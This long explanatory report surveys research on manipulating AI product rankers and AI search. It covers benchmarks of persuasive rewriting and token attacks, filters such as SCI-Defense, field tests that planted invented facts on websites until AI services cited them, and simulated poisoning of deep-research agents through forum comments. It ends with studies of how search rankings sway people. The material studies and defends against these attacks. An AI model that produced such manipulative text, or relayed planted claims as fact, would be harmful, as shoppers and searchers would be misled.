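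The term GEO comes from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the paper found that adding citations, quotations or statistics to a source could raise its visibility in AI-written answers by up to about 40%. This measured how prominently the source featured inside an answer, though people sometimes take it as a gain in rank. When Yu and colleagues applied the paper's nine rewriting styles to Amazon listings, the target reached the top three for 7% to 9% of queries, compared with 7.1% before the rewrite. CORE had a much larger effect on the ranking than these single rewrites, using long arguments that it revised after seeing the model's response.

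### Fifteen methods under the same test

Researchers had usually tested each method with their own products, prompts and models, so nobody could say which worked best. Nimase and colleagues released a common test of 15 methods in May 2026. It covers 83 lists of 7 to 10 items, mostly products, and every item takes a turn as the target, which gives 729 targets. The language model ranks each list in ten random orders, and the researchers take the target's median rank. They then calculate

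gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A move from sixth to fourth in a list of ten is a gain of 2/9, or 0.22. The table gives results on Llama-3.1-8B, with the average gain converted to places in a list of ten.

| Method | What the attacker uses | Average gain | Places in a list of ten | Moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues' tokens | The ranker's weights | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
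| StealthRank tokens | The ranker's weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| One request for persuasive text | No access to the ranker | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
| Authoritative rewrite | No access to the ranker | 0.083 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Added statistics | No access to the ranker | 0.090 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Added quotations | No access to the ranker | 0.105 | 0.9 | 15% |
| All rewriting styles combined | No access to the ranker | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
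| Tree search | Repeated queries to the ranker | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |

In the tree search, a language model proposes additions, and the software tests them on the ranker and builds on the best five, for up to five rounds. StealthRank is another gradient-based method designed to keep its text fluent.

The gradient methods had the most access to the ranker but did worst, probably because they optimised their tokens for one ranking prompt and were tested on another. Nimase and colleagues note that an attacker who knew the real prompt might do much better. The effect of a persuasive passage depends less on the exact prompt. The tree search had the advantage of seeing how the ranker responded to the deployed prompt, but its lead over the combined rewrite was not statistically significant.

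The test procedure made a large difference. The same StealthRank texts had an average gain of 0.25 under StealthRank's original evaluation script but 0.05 under the common one. The scripts differed in several ways, including the wording of the query and the format of the prompt, and the researchers did not test the effect of each difference separately. One of the researchers, Xiyang Hu, had also worked on StealthRank and on Xing and colleagues' method, so the benchmark reports weaker results for Hu's own earlier work.

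The methods ranked in a similar order on all four language models, but the size of their gains varied. The combined rewrite gained 0.279 on Mistral-7B and 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini. No method reached a gain of 0.1 on GPT-4o-mini, which would be about one place in a list of ten. Adding quotations raised the target product on all four language models but lowered it on a conventional neural reranker, where the gain was −0.103. If a system uses such a reranker to choose a short list for a language model, a seller who adds quotations could therefore keep the listing from reaching the language model.

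CORE was not among the 15 methods. The most similar one was the tree search, which also revises text after querying the ranker, but it moved 24% of targets to first place, compared with about 80% for CORE. The two figures aren't directly comparable because CORE's test used different models and always started the target in last place, and CORE's texts are long. In Yu and colleagues' version of the attack, listings with the added text had a median length of 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for ordinary listings.

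Filters caught some kinds of manipulated description more reliably than others. Nimase and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether each description was meant to influence a ranking system, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 6% of the originals. The model caught every StealthRank text and 76% of the descriptions with added quotations, but only 31% of the combined rewrites and 10% of the authoritative ones. A filter based on a list of promotional words caught 74% of the combined rewrites but only 19% of the descriptions with added statistics. Together, the two filters caught more manipulation but wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

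### A filter that looks for arguments

SCI-Defense, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2026, looks for text that argues with the ranker. A language model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices:

- claims of authority, such as a pile of certifications or expert endorsements
- social proof, such as "everyone is switching"
- false scarcity or urgency
- comparisons that disparage rivals
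- a story or chain of reasoning that leads the reader to choose this product

The system takes a weighted average of the five scores, and compares it with a second number that depends only on the highest score, m:

b(m) = 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65), if m is at least 0.65

The listing's final score is the larger of the two, and the system flags a listing at 0.55. A listing whose strongest device scores 0.7 gets b = 0.53 and will usually pass. If that device scores 0.8, b is 0.59 and the system moves the listing to the bottom of the ranking. In practice, one forceful device determines whether a listing is flagged, so the shop can tell the seller which one it was. Two smaller checks test for unnatural strings and for listings that exaggerate their relevance.

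On 1,152 CORE attacks, the system caught 89.6% of the reasoning texts and 96.2% of the reviews. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 unaltered texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product or page into the top three. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the listings and acted as the judge, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise. However, GPT-4o agreed with the original judge on 98.9% of a sample.

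An error rate of 1.2% is still a problem for a large shop. If 100 of 10,000 listings carry a CORE attack, the filter would catch about 93 of them but would also flag about 119 of the 9,900 honest listings. More than half of the listings it demoted would be honest.

A simple length limit did nearly as well in this test, catching 87% of the reasoning texts and 80% of the reviews with a 1.1% false alarm rate. When the researchers shortened the attacks to the length of an honest listing, the length limit became useless, while the persuasion scores still separated most attacks from honest text. But the short attacks that still worked were also the mildest. They put the target in the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, and SCI-Defense at its normal threshold reduced this only to between 15% and 19%.

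The filter catches less manipulation when the text doesn't sound like a sales pitch. On web passages, it caught 50% of the reasoning texts and 77% of the reviews. It caught 70% of rewrites with invented quotations, but only 2.7% of those with added statistics and 2.1% of those with a more authoritative tone. It caught under 1% of listings that claimed to suit every user and purpose, although the claim improved the product's rank in 17.5% of queries.

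These results show that SCI-Defense can separate CORE's arguments from typical listings, which is a narrower task than separating manipulation from honest marketing. By design, the judge does not assess whether a claim is true, so a false statistic in a neutral tone will probably pass, and a truthful seller who says bluntly that a named rival's hose splits under pressure could lose their place. The system flagged only 1.7% of rewrites that improved style, such as those using simpler words, but the tests had no group of truthful listings written to persuade, which are the ones such a filter is most likely to penalise unfairly. TopCited.ai, one of the affiliations listed on the paper, already runs the system in production.

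### Where optimisation ends

Few people would object if the seller of a boat alarm truthfully added to its description that it meets a marine safety standard. Inventing a customer is clearly manipulation. Researchers disagree about the edits in between, and sometimes one treats an edit as legitimate while another calls the same edit manipulation.

Nimase and colleagues class added statistics, quotations and citations as "white-hat", the search industry's term for acceptable practice. Yu and colleagues class the same edits as manipulation, along with keyword stuffing and an authoritative tone, because they fabricate or inflate content. They accept only changes of style. *SafeGEO* (2026) presents generative engine optimisation as an extension of ordinary search optimisation, but also studies it as an attack by sellers on AI systems that recommend products.

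This disagreement is partly about whether GEO rewrites stick to the facts. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, describe the rewrites as factually consistent with the originals, while Yu and colleagues describe made-up numbers and fabricated sources. Each description could be accurate for some rewrites. A language model asked to add statistics to a listing may well invent them if it is given none, but the same request can produce a better listing if the seller supplies real test results. The name of the technique therefore isn't enough to tell whether a particular edit is honest.

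Li and colleagues say that optimisation and manipulation use the same mechanism but differ in intent. A ranker has only the text, which may not reveal intent. In their defence against manipulation, they train a reranker on groups of three documents (an original, a GEO rewrite of it and another relevant page) to place the rewrite below the other two. A second stage gives the answer-writing model guidance on which sources to use. The two stages together cut the average success rate of seven attack methods from 50.3% to 6.2%, while the model kept 94% of its use of honest evidence. However, the training treats every rewrite as an attack, so the reranker could also demote the page of a seller who used the same tool to present true information more clearly.

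Jin and colleagues give the strongest reason for tolerating some optimisation. The language models mostly repeated the order they received, so small businesses near the bottom of the list have little chance of being recommended, and CORE could make them visible. Promoting the tenth product helps the shopper if it is the best one. But CORE promotes whatever came tenth without checking whether it is better, and a large company can use it as easily as a small one.

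One practical test is whether the seller would publish the text if only people were going to read it. Hidden instructions and meaningless strings fail this test. CORE's fake reviews might pass, since they could also persuade people, but they fail a simpler test, which is whether the text is true. To check that, a shop needs evidence from outside the listing, such as purchase records or safety certificates. Rules could also require sellers to disclose what they have done. *Position* (2026) argues that the governance of GEO should target disclosure, concentration and gaps in academic research.

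Some cases are clearly manipulation rather than ordinary optimisation. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) reports that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products.

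## Planted web posts that appeared in live AI search answers

In the tests of CORE and similar methods, the researchers gave the seller's text directly to the language model. On a live AI search service, someone must first publish the text where the service searches. The service must then fetch it, select it over other pages and use it in an answer. In March and April 2026, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence by posting invented facts on ordinary websites and asking ten services about them.

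### Finding out where to post

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, first mapped which sites AI search services cite. They put 120 questions, in Chinese and English, to four services from the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The questions asked for product recommendations, technical details, news and opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 different sites.

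Some services drew heavily on a few sites. Twenty sites supplied 70.8% of the citations in Wenxin, Baidu's assistant, but only 20.5% of those in DeepSeek. The most-cited sites differed between services, and some belonged to the service's own parent company. ByteDance sites supplied 25.9% of the citations in Doubao, which ByteDance owns, 13.5 times their share on other services. Grok cited about 52 pages per question, while Qwen cited fewer than seven. Grok therefore accounts for more than a third of all citations, and the combined figures do not represent the other services well.

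On average, 8.2 of each service's ten most-cited sites published material from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open three accounts on each of 22 publishing platforms and to publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. Fifteen platforms had low or moderate barriers to both steps, and 18 put posts online within minutes or with no visible delay for review. Reddit was among the harder platforms because new users need a record of well-received posts and its communities are strict about deleting material.

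The publishing site and the AI service each control only part of this process. Sohu, a Chinese web portal, checks a post against its own rules. An AI service may later present that post as evidence in an answer that nobody at Sohu has reviewed.

### An invented protocol

To tell whether an answer had used a planted post, Liu and colleagues needed a subject that nobody else had written about. They made up the Cactus Gravity Protocol and an institute that had supposedly shown that the protocol cut cavitation (the formation of bubbles) in fuel tanks by 94.7%. None of the ten services returned any facts about the protocol before the articles were planted, so an answer that later contained the invented names and figures had almost certainly drawn on those articles.

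The researchers also wrote about an invented ergonomic keyboard and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. They published an article about each of the three topics on nine platforms that the services favoured, then asked every service five questions a day about each topic for a week.

Eight of the ten services cited an article about the protocol within seven days. The table covers each service's answers only from the day of its first citation onwards.

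| Service | Answers counted | Cited a planted article | Contained a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

These rates look high partly because the count starts with a success. Over the whole week and all three topics, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted article and 7.5% contained a marker. Perplexity repeatedly cited the articles but never used a marker, so citation counts alone would overstate how much the posts changed its answers.

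The posts had much less success on the programmer debate, which real authors had already covered at length. Only three services cited them, and after the first citation only 3.5% of answers contained a marker. Three services also cited the keyboard posts, and 4.7% of later answers contained a marker. The three topics differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of existing coverage. It does suggest that manipulators can most easily influence answers to questions nobody else has answered.

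After 11 days the researchers deleted all the articles, but they kept asking the AI systems questions for four more days. Citations became rarer, but Doubao was still citing deleted articles about the protocol at the end. AI answers may therefore take some time to change after a website removes a false post.

### One well-placed post against forty

Liu and colleagues found that the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. For this test, they wrote pairs of articles about five little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure, length and timing but gave conflicting details. One went on a site that the services had often cited, and the other on one they had rarely or never cited.

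The article on the favoured site appeared first in all five pairs. The researchers then added more posts on the less favoured sites. In the best case, a service picked up the material after 20 posts. In the worst, 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week. Five pairs with different subjects and sites aren't enough to establish how many posts on a less favoured site match one on a favoured site. But the choice of site could determine whether a post appeared at all, and the laboratory attacks on rerankers left out site reputation.

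Posting more articles on a favoured site increased citations, but by less and less. One article on Sohu about an invented product led to 24 citations across the ten services, while 20 articles led to 128. Each number of articles was tested with a different invented product, so the products may explain part of the difference.

### Ten more topics, and one that failed

Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ten new invented topics, including a smart door latch, a bookstore and a late-night soymilk stall. They posted once about each topic on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a site for programmers, which had been the strongest locations in the first test. For a week, they asked ten services three questions a day about each topic, which gave 210 answers per topic.

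Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a planted page and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker. Planting succeeded for nine of the ten topics, with citation rates from 22% for the door latch to 58% for a photography project. DeepSeek cited no planted pages on any topic.

The failed topic was an aroma storage box. The services apparently misread or rewrote its name and fetched pages about other things. This also suggests a weakness in the test as a model of real manipulation, since someone who has never heard of an invented soymilk stall is unlikely to ask for it by name.

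Liu and colleagues do not claim that planted posts can reliably control arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. They avoided health, finance, politics and public safety, partly to prevent harm, and most of their topics had little competition. The exact rates come from one campaign and may change whenever a service updates its system.

### A $14 purchase

Manipulators can hire companies to do this work. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies advertising GEO or closely related services. Those aimed at English-speaking customers had entry prices of $29 to $2,500 a month. The team then bought a Chinese vendor's cheapest option for $14, posing as researchers who wanted more visibility for a new publication. The publication was about an imaging technique that the team had made up, including its markers.

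The payment cleared at 18:16. By 18:44 the vendor had placed 13 posts on five sites, and at 19:44 Doubao cited one of the Sohu posts and repeated the markers. The purchase shows that a customer needs neither technical skill nor much money. However, this result covers only Doubao, and one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such vendors succeed.

The vendor used established accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. A sudden change of subject, near-identical posts on several sites and closely spaced posting times could help a platform find such campaigns. Nobody has measured how often a detector based on these signs would wrongly flag an honest marketing department.

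### Why one comment can affect many questions

A deep-research agent divides a question into parts, runs many searches, and writes a long report from what it finds. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a Cornell Tech study first released in May, found that these searches often lead back to the same few forum threads and videos. Running more searches may therefore protect the user less than expected, because one false page can still be a large part of the evidence.

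They measure this with a page's recurrence:

recurrence = questions for which the agent fetches the page / all questions on the topic

The agent OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for each of 11 differently worded questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. A manipulator who comments on such a page doesn't have to guess how users will phrase the question.

Repeated searching also gives a page more chances to appear. If each search has a probability r of returning the page, and the agent runs k searches, then

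chance of fetching it at least once = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 10%, ten searches have a 65% chance of fetching the page at least once. The real gain is smaller than this formula gives because searches for the same question resemble one another, but more searches still raise the chance.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack on three open-source agents to avoid putting false material on the live web. Their software intercepted the search results and altered the snippet of the user-written page that the agent fetched most often for that topic. It added about 13 words promoting something that did not exist. In one case, the agent then recommended a fictitious Mexican restaurant in Austin, citing Reddit. The table gives the averages.

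| Agent | Pages fetched per question | Edited page fetched | Report named the invented item, once fetched | Report named it, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57% | 38% | 22% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 28.4 | 76% | 49% | 37% |

The last column is the product of the previous two. The agents that fetched more pages were more likely to fetch the edited one, which is consistent with the formula, but they also differ in other ways.

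The snippet test favours the attacker, because 13 words make up a large part of a typical snippet of about 25 words, and a real search engine might not display them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, three of which ended with a longer planted passage of about 130 words. The reports still named the invented item in 18% to 31% of all runs. Success also depended on the subject: when an agent had fetched the edited snippet, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in its report 45% to 100% of the time, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared at most 30% of the time.

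All three agents wrote with GPT-4o-mini, a small model well behind those of late 2026, and a stronger model might be more sceptical. Commercial agents also differ in how often they cite user-written pages. Across the same 176 questions, these pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research, so an edited comment would have little chance of influencing OpenAI's service.

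Excluding all user-written pages would stop this attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, an automated quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They doubt that the score reflects the loss of first-hand experience, which people often go to forums to find. A fluency filter would again miss the planted text because it was slightly more fluent than the real comments.

After an early version of the paper came out, a Reddit community about medical supplements realised it was already a target and changed its moderation. Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack on 460 questions about supplements. In 10% of cases, the agent's report named a compound that does not exist.

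### The bracelet that did not exist

The best-known public demonstration aired on the evening show about business misconduct that CCTV, China's state broadcaster, runs each Consumer Rights Day (15 March). 环球网's *3·15晚会曝光!有人向AI“投毒”,你搜索的答案可能是广告*, a copy of CCTV's report, describes how an industry insider bought GEO software from an online shop and invented a smart bracelet called the Apollo-9, with features including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level" battery life.

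The software wrote promotional articles and published two of them on accounts that the insider had prepared. Two hours later, an AI model asked about the Apollo-9 repeated the impossible features and recommended the bracelet for older users. Over three days, the insider then published 11 more pieces disguised as eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one customer review. After that, two AI models answered a general request for a smart health bracelet by putting the Apollo-9 near the top of their recommendations.

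The second result shows more than the Fudan protocol test because the question did not name the product and real bracelets were competing for the same places. But CCTV's report doesn't name the models or say how many the insider tried, so it provides an example but no success rate.

The insider explained that varied posts work better because the models compare sources. Agreement between independent reviewers is good evidence, but 11 articles from one piece of software provide no more evidence than one. An answer that cites several of them can still look well supported.

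China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) reports that three-month GEO subscriptions on Chinese shopping sites cost 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could guarantee a place in the top three on any AI platform. The Fudan results do not support that guarantee.

The trade continued after the exposé. 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's investigation from June, found that the publicity had made more people aware of the trade. Some vendors now called their service "source management" instead of promising to influence AI answers. The newspaper describes a little-known liquor brand that used small websites to claim a higher overall score than Moutai and Wuliangye, two of China's most famous spirits. Several AI platforms then included it among the country's top ten.

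### Did anyone act on the answers?

For a planted claim to do harm, people have to ask a relevant question, receive an answer containing the claim, and act on it:

people who act = people who ask × share of answers with the claim × share of readers who act

The Fudan team measured only how often markers appeared in answers. If 1,000 people had put the ten-topic questions to the same mix of services, about 288 would have received an answer containing a marker. The number who would have believed it, or spent money because of it, could be anywhere from none to all of them. Zhang and colleagues' simulation had no human readers either, and CCTV couldn't measure purchases of its bracelet because it wasn't for sale.

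Outside the experiments, the Beijing investigation mentions fake reviews that influenced coffee machine purchases, but gives no numbers. Several users told its reporters that with ordinary search they could at least open a few links and compare them, whereas an AI answer gives them a finished conclusion. These accounts are self-reported and not based on logs of what the users opened.

At least one user has reportedly lost money after acting on a false AI answer. In *AI被投毒案例是怎么回事？*, a Chinese consumer blogger, 老李看消费 (2026), describes a man in Zhengzhou who asked an AI about repairing a washing machine and received a false customer-service number. A repairman came, pretended to fix the machine for four minutes, and took 240 yuan, or about $35. The blogger says scammers had used GEO to plant the number, but this is hard to confirm from a self-published account. Scammers also post false numbers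 online to catch people using ordinary search, and an AI service could pick those up even if nobody had targeted it.

The case still shows that this kind of fraud requires little persuasion. A false product review has to overcome a shopper's doubts and competition from other products, but a person with a broken washing machine has already decided to call someone and only needs the number. Looking it up on the manufacturer's website would probably have exposed the fraud in about a minute.

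### How the services responded

Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten services. Six (ChatGPT, Doubao, Google AI, Kimi, Perplexity and Qwen) acknowledged the report and indicated that they would consider it when developing their products. These responses do not show whether any of the services has changed anything.

Google had by then added AI answers to the wording of its spam policies. The old definition of spam, which Search Engine Land reproduced, covered techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into ranking content highly. The current policy page also includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google's *Latest documentation updates* describes the May 2026 change as a clarification that the existing policies apply to AI responses too. PPC Land's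 *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) also points out that it introduces no new rules.

These penalties are harder to apply to someone who comments on another person's website than to a manipulator who owns one. One Google policy targets material that outsiders place on a well-ranked site mainly to exploit its reputation, but it does not treat forums and comment sections as violations, since they exist for outsiders to post in. Google's general ban on manipulation still covers a planted comment, but the commenter has no site there for Google to penalise, and demoting the entire forum would also penalise everyone who posted there honestly.

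An official of the China Advertising Association told 北京青年报 in an interview that DeepSeek treats government sites, official brand sites and central media as core sources, and accounts without news credentials as high-risk. This could help explain why DeepSeek cited neither the invented protocol nor any of the ten later topics. However, the Fudan tests took place about two months before the interview, and the researchers could not see how DeepSeek chose its sources. In October 2026, DeepSeek opened its search system to outside developers and said that the system filters out GEO manipulation. The commentator 寻空 noted in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* (2026) that announcing a filter does not prove that it can recognise every case.

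China's internet regulator has also made AI data poisoning a priority in an enforcement campaign, and some Chinese journalists and academics want an official list of approved sources that AI models would use first. Such a list would make cheap posts from unknown accounts less useful, but vendors can get round it by placing material on news sites. An employee of one vendor told the Beijing newspaper that they already pay for this because the models give established media more weight. An approved list could lead vendors to spend more of their money this way.

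China Media Project accepts that the danger to consumers is real, but argues that the Chinese state already builds political bias into the country's AI models and that concern about "poisoning" can help justify further control. A list that favours state media might protect someone choosing a bracelet but give someone asking a political question fewer independent sources.

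## The experiment that varied people's trust in top search results

The field tests of planted posts measured what AI services wrote and involved no human readers. Other researchers have studied how people use search results, mostly with ordinary ranked lists. Their experiments show that people favour the top results even when the researchers have secretly scrambled the order. It is harder to show that the cause is trust learned from years of good results.

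Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich (2024) gave people a good or a bad experience with a search engine, then showed them biased results to test whether the earlier experience changed how much the bias swayed them. The bias seemed to sway people twice as much after the good experience, but the difference almost disappears when the analysis includes everyone who took part. The full manuscript appears in Epstein's *America's Digital Shield* (2023), written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

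### When the best result is at the bottom

For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Pan and colleagues reordered Google results without telling participants, to find out whether they followed the ranking or the content. According to the summary in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024), people were more likely to click high-ranked results even when independent judges had rated those the least relevant in the list.

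Keane and colleagues (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, measured how much people trust top search results. Thirty science students in Dublin used a simulated copy of Google to answer 16 questions, such as who invented the programming language Java. For each query, the copy showed ten results either in Google's order or in reverse. All the students thought they were using the real Google.

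In the normal order, Google's top result got 70% of first clicks. In the reversed order, that result came last and got 10%, while the least relevant result came first and got 41%. The ranking therefore misled many students, but not all. Another 14 students ranked results from shuffled lists and agreed closely with Google, so people could recognise the better results if they examined them.

Keane and colleagues considered two explanations. People may have learned to trust the search engine, or they may simply be satisficing, which means stopping at the first result that seems good enough. In a simple model of satisficing, a person reads down the list and accepts each result with some probability a:

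P(click result k) = aₖ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₖ₋₁)

If every result has a 50% chance of being accepted, the first gets 50% of the clicks, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. Clicks fall steeply although nobody in the model trusts the ranking. Keane and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people favoured the top of the list even when the results appeared as plain text, which is some evidence against the idea that people are responding to a search engine they trust.

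### Rankings that change votes

In five experiments with 4,556 people, Epstein and Robertson (2015) measured whether a biased ranking changed people's voting preferences, because people can click a result and still reject its claims. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, researched the candidates on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then chose again. The search results were real web pages. Some participants saw pages favouring one candidate first, while others saw pages favouring a rival first.

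The researchers called the resulting change the search engine manipulation effect. Their main measure is

vote manipulation power = (votes after − votes before) / votes before

where the votes are those for whichever candidate the ranking favoured. In the largest American experiment, which used an old Australian election, 1,400 people saw a biased ranking. Votes for the favoured candidates rose from 701 to 961, or by 37.1%. This may sound as if more than a third of the participants changed their minds, but the net change was 260 people out of 1,400, or 18.6%.

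The effect was smaller among people who knew the candidates. In an experiment with 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, the increase was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson also give a figure of 19.8%, but this is misleading as an average effect because it excludes 56 people for moving away from the favoured candidate.

Noticing the bias did not clearly protect people from it. In the American experiment, votes for the favoured candidate rose by 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and by 36.3% among the rest. But 120 people are too few to show that noticing made the effect worse.

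These experiments measure what a biased ranking can do, but they can't show whether Google biases its results, as Epstein alleged to the Senate. The researchers also reordered all the results, whereas someone who manipulates a single page usually leaves most of the list unchanged.

### Five warm-up searches

Epstein's team wanted to explain why the effect was so large. Studies they cite found that the candidate listed first on a ballot typically gains 3% to 15%, so a high position in a list didn't seem to be enough to account for it.

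The researchers attribute this trust to operant conditioning, in which people repeat a behaviour because a reward tends to follow it. Someone who searches for a football score clicks the top result and gets the score. After thousands of such searches, they turn to the top result out of habit, even for questions with no single right answer, such as which candidate is better. If this is correct, accurate answers to factual searches build trust that a manipulator can exploit in searches on contested questions.

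According to the manuscript's abstract, 86% of searches are for simple facts. That figure comes from the 100 most common search terms, 86 of which were short queries for a fact or a particular website. Less common searches may well differ.

The team recruited 551 American voters through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. Everyone began with five factual questions, such as the capital of Lesotho, and had two minutes to find each answer on Kadoodle. Two groups saw the same 12 results in different orders. The first result always contained the answer for 312 people, while for the other 239 the answer could be anywhere except in the first two places. After each search, people took a multiple-choice test and immediately learned whether they were right, which people seldom do in ordinary searches.

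The researchers called these the High-Trust and Low-Trust groups, but they never measured trust in the search engine. In their questionnaires, they asked only about trust in the candidates. "Top-answer group" and "buried-answer group" are more accurate names.

Everyone then had up to 15 minutes to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for prime minister in the 2015 UK election. On average, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at only 1.3 out of 10. The software showed everyone the same 30 results in one of three randomly assigned orders: pages favouring Cameron first, pages favouring Miliband first, or the two alternating.

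The main analysis covers only the people who answered all five warm-up questions correctly. The first two rows of the table exclude people who saw the alternating order.

| Measure | Top-answer group | Buried-answer group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in votes for the favoured candidate | 34.6% | 17.1% | 0.001 |
| Shift towards that candidate on an 11-point scale | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Time spent searching | 323 seconds | 409 seconds | 0.006 |
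| Results opened | 6.1 | 7.7 | 0.006 |
| Time on results from beyond the first page of the list | 20 seconds | 51 seconds | under 0.001 |

The p value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the warm-up had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. The two groups differed significantly in their choice of candidate but not on the finer voting scale. Of six comparisons of how their opinions of the candidates had changed, only one showed a significant difference.

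The people in the buried-answer group looked further down the list but were no better at spotting the bias. About 32% of those who saw a biased ranking reported noticing it, compared with 35% in the top-answer group.

### Who passed the warm-up

Random assignment protects an experiment against pre-existing differences between groups, apart from those due to chance. The filter on warm-up answers removed much of that protection because one warm-up was far harder than the other. It kept 255 of the 312 people in the top-answer group (82%) but only 100 of the 239 in the buried-answer group (42%). Those who found every buried answer in time may have been unusually quick or persistent searchers, who would have read more widely regardless of what the warm-up taught them.

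Invented numbers can show the effect of such a filter. Suppose that 42 of every 100 people are persistent searchers, that a biased ranking persuades 10% of them and 27% of everyone else, and that the warm-up has no effect on anyone. Only the 42 persistent searchers pass the hard warm-up, so the bias persuades 10% of those left in the buried-answer group. The same 42 people and 40 others pass the easy warm-up, so the bias persuades 18% of those left in the top-answer group. The filter alone makes the bias appear nearly twice as effective in the top-answer group.

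Epstein's team used the filter because someone who never found a buried answer received no reward for looking lower in the results, and so may not have learned anything. But the team could not identify the people in the top-answer group who would have failed the harder test, so the filtered groups are not a fair comparison.

The manuscript's supplement also gives results for the people excluded from the main analysis. The next table covers only people who saw a biased ranking. Its vote counts are calculated from the published percentages and group sizes, and its last column shows the net gain in votes divided by the number of people.

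| Group | People | Votes before | Votes after | Increase in votes | Net share who switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-answer, all five correct | 185 | 107 | 144 | 34.6% | 20% |
| Buried-answer, all five correct | 63 | 35 | 41 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Top-answer, at least one wrong | 32 | 19 | 28 | 47.4% | 28% |
| Buried-answer, at least one wrong | 91 | 37 | 59 | 59.5% | 24% |
| Top-answer, everyone | 217 | 126 | 172 | 36.5% | 21% |
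| Buried-answer, everyone | 154 | 72 | 100 | 38.9% | 18% |

With everyone included, the percentage increase in votes for the favoured candidate is slightly larger in the buried-answer group, which is the opposite of the prediction. The net share of people who switched is still slightly larger in the top-answer group. The results differ because fewer people in the buried-answer group preferred the favoured candidate at the start, so each extra vote produced a larger percentage increase. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

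These results don't disprove the hypothesis. If the warm-up had worked only on the 42% who found every buried answer, the overall difference would have been a few percentage points, which is about what the last column shows. The experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from no effect.

Even within the filtered groups, the evidence is weaker than p = 0.001 suggests. The reported test statistic matches a calculation with groups of 255 and 100 people, which wrongly includes those who saw the alternating order. It also treats the percentage increase in votes as a share of participants. The published statistics imply that 46 people in the top-answer group switched to the favoured candidate and 9 switched away, compared with 11 and 5 in the buried-answer group. A test on the net share who switched gives a p of about 0.15, which agrees better with the result on the 11-point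 scale.

The groups were also surprisingly unequal, with 312 people in one and 239 in the other. If each person had an equal chance of joining either group, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 500 experiments. The team began with 806 records and removed those of people who clicked on nothing, had poor English or knew too much about the candidates. The team does not explain the difference in group sizes in the manuscript. Perhaps more people gave up on the harder warm-up, or the software was not set to make the groups equal.

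The evidence that the warm-up changed how people searched is stronger, because it does not depend on the filter. Across all 551 people, the buried-answer group opened an average of 7.3 results and searched for 377 seconds, compared with 6.0 results and 322 seconds in the top-answer group. Five searches were enough to increase scrutiny, at least for the next few minutes on the same website. Epstein's team suggest that the old habit was easy to disrupt because it had been rewarded almost every time, so people quickly noticed when the rewards stopped.

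### The same figure in 2016

An earlier conference abstract, *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016), seems to describe the same experiment. It reported a shift of 44.2% in the high-trust group and 17.1% in the low-trust group. The later manuscript gives the same figure for the low-trust group.

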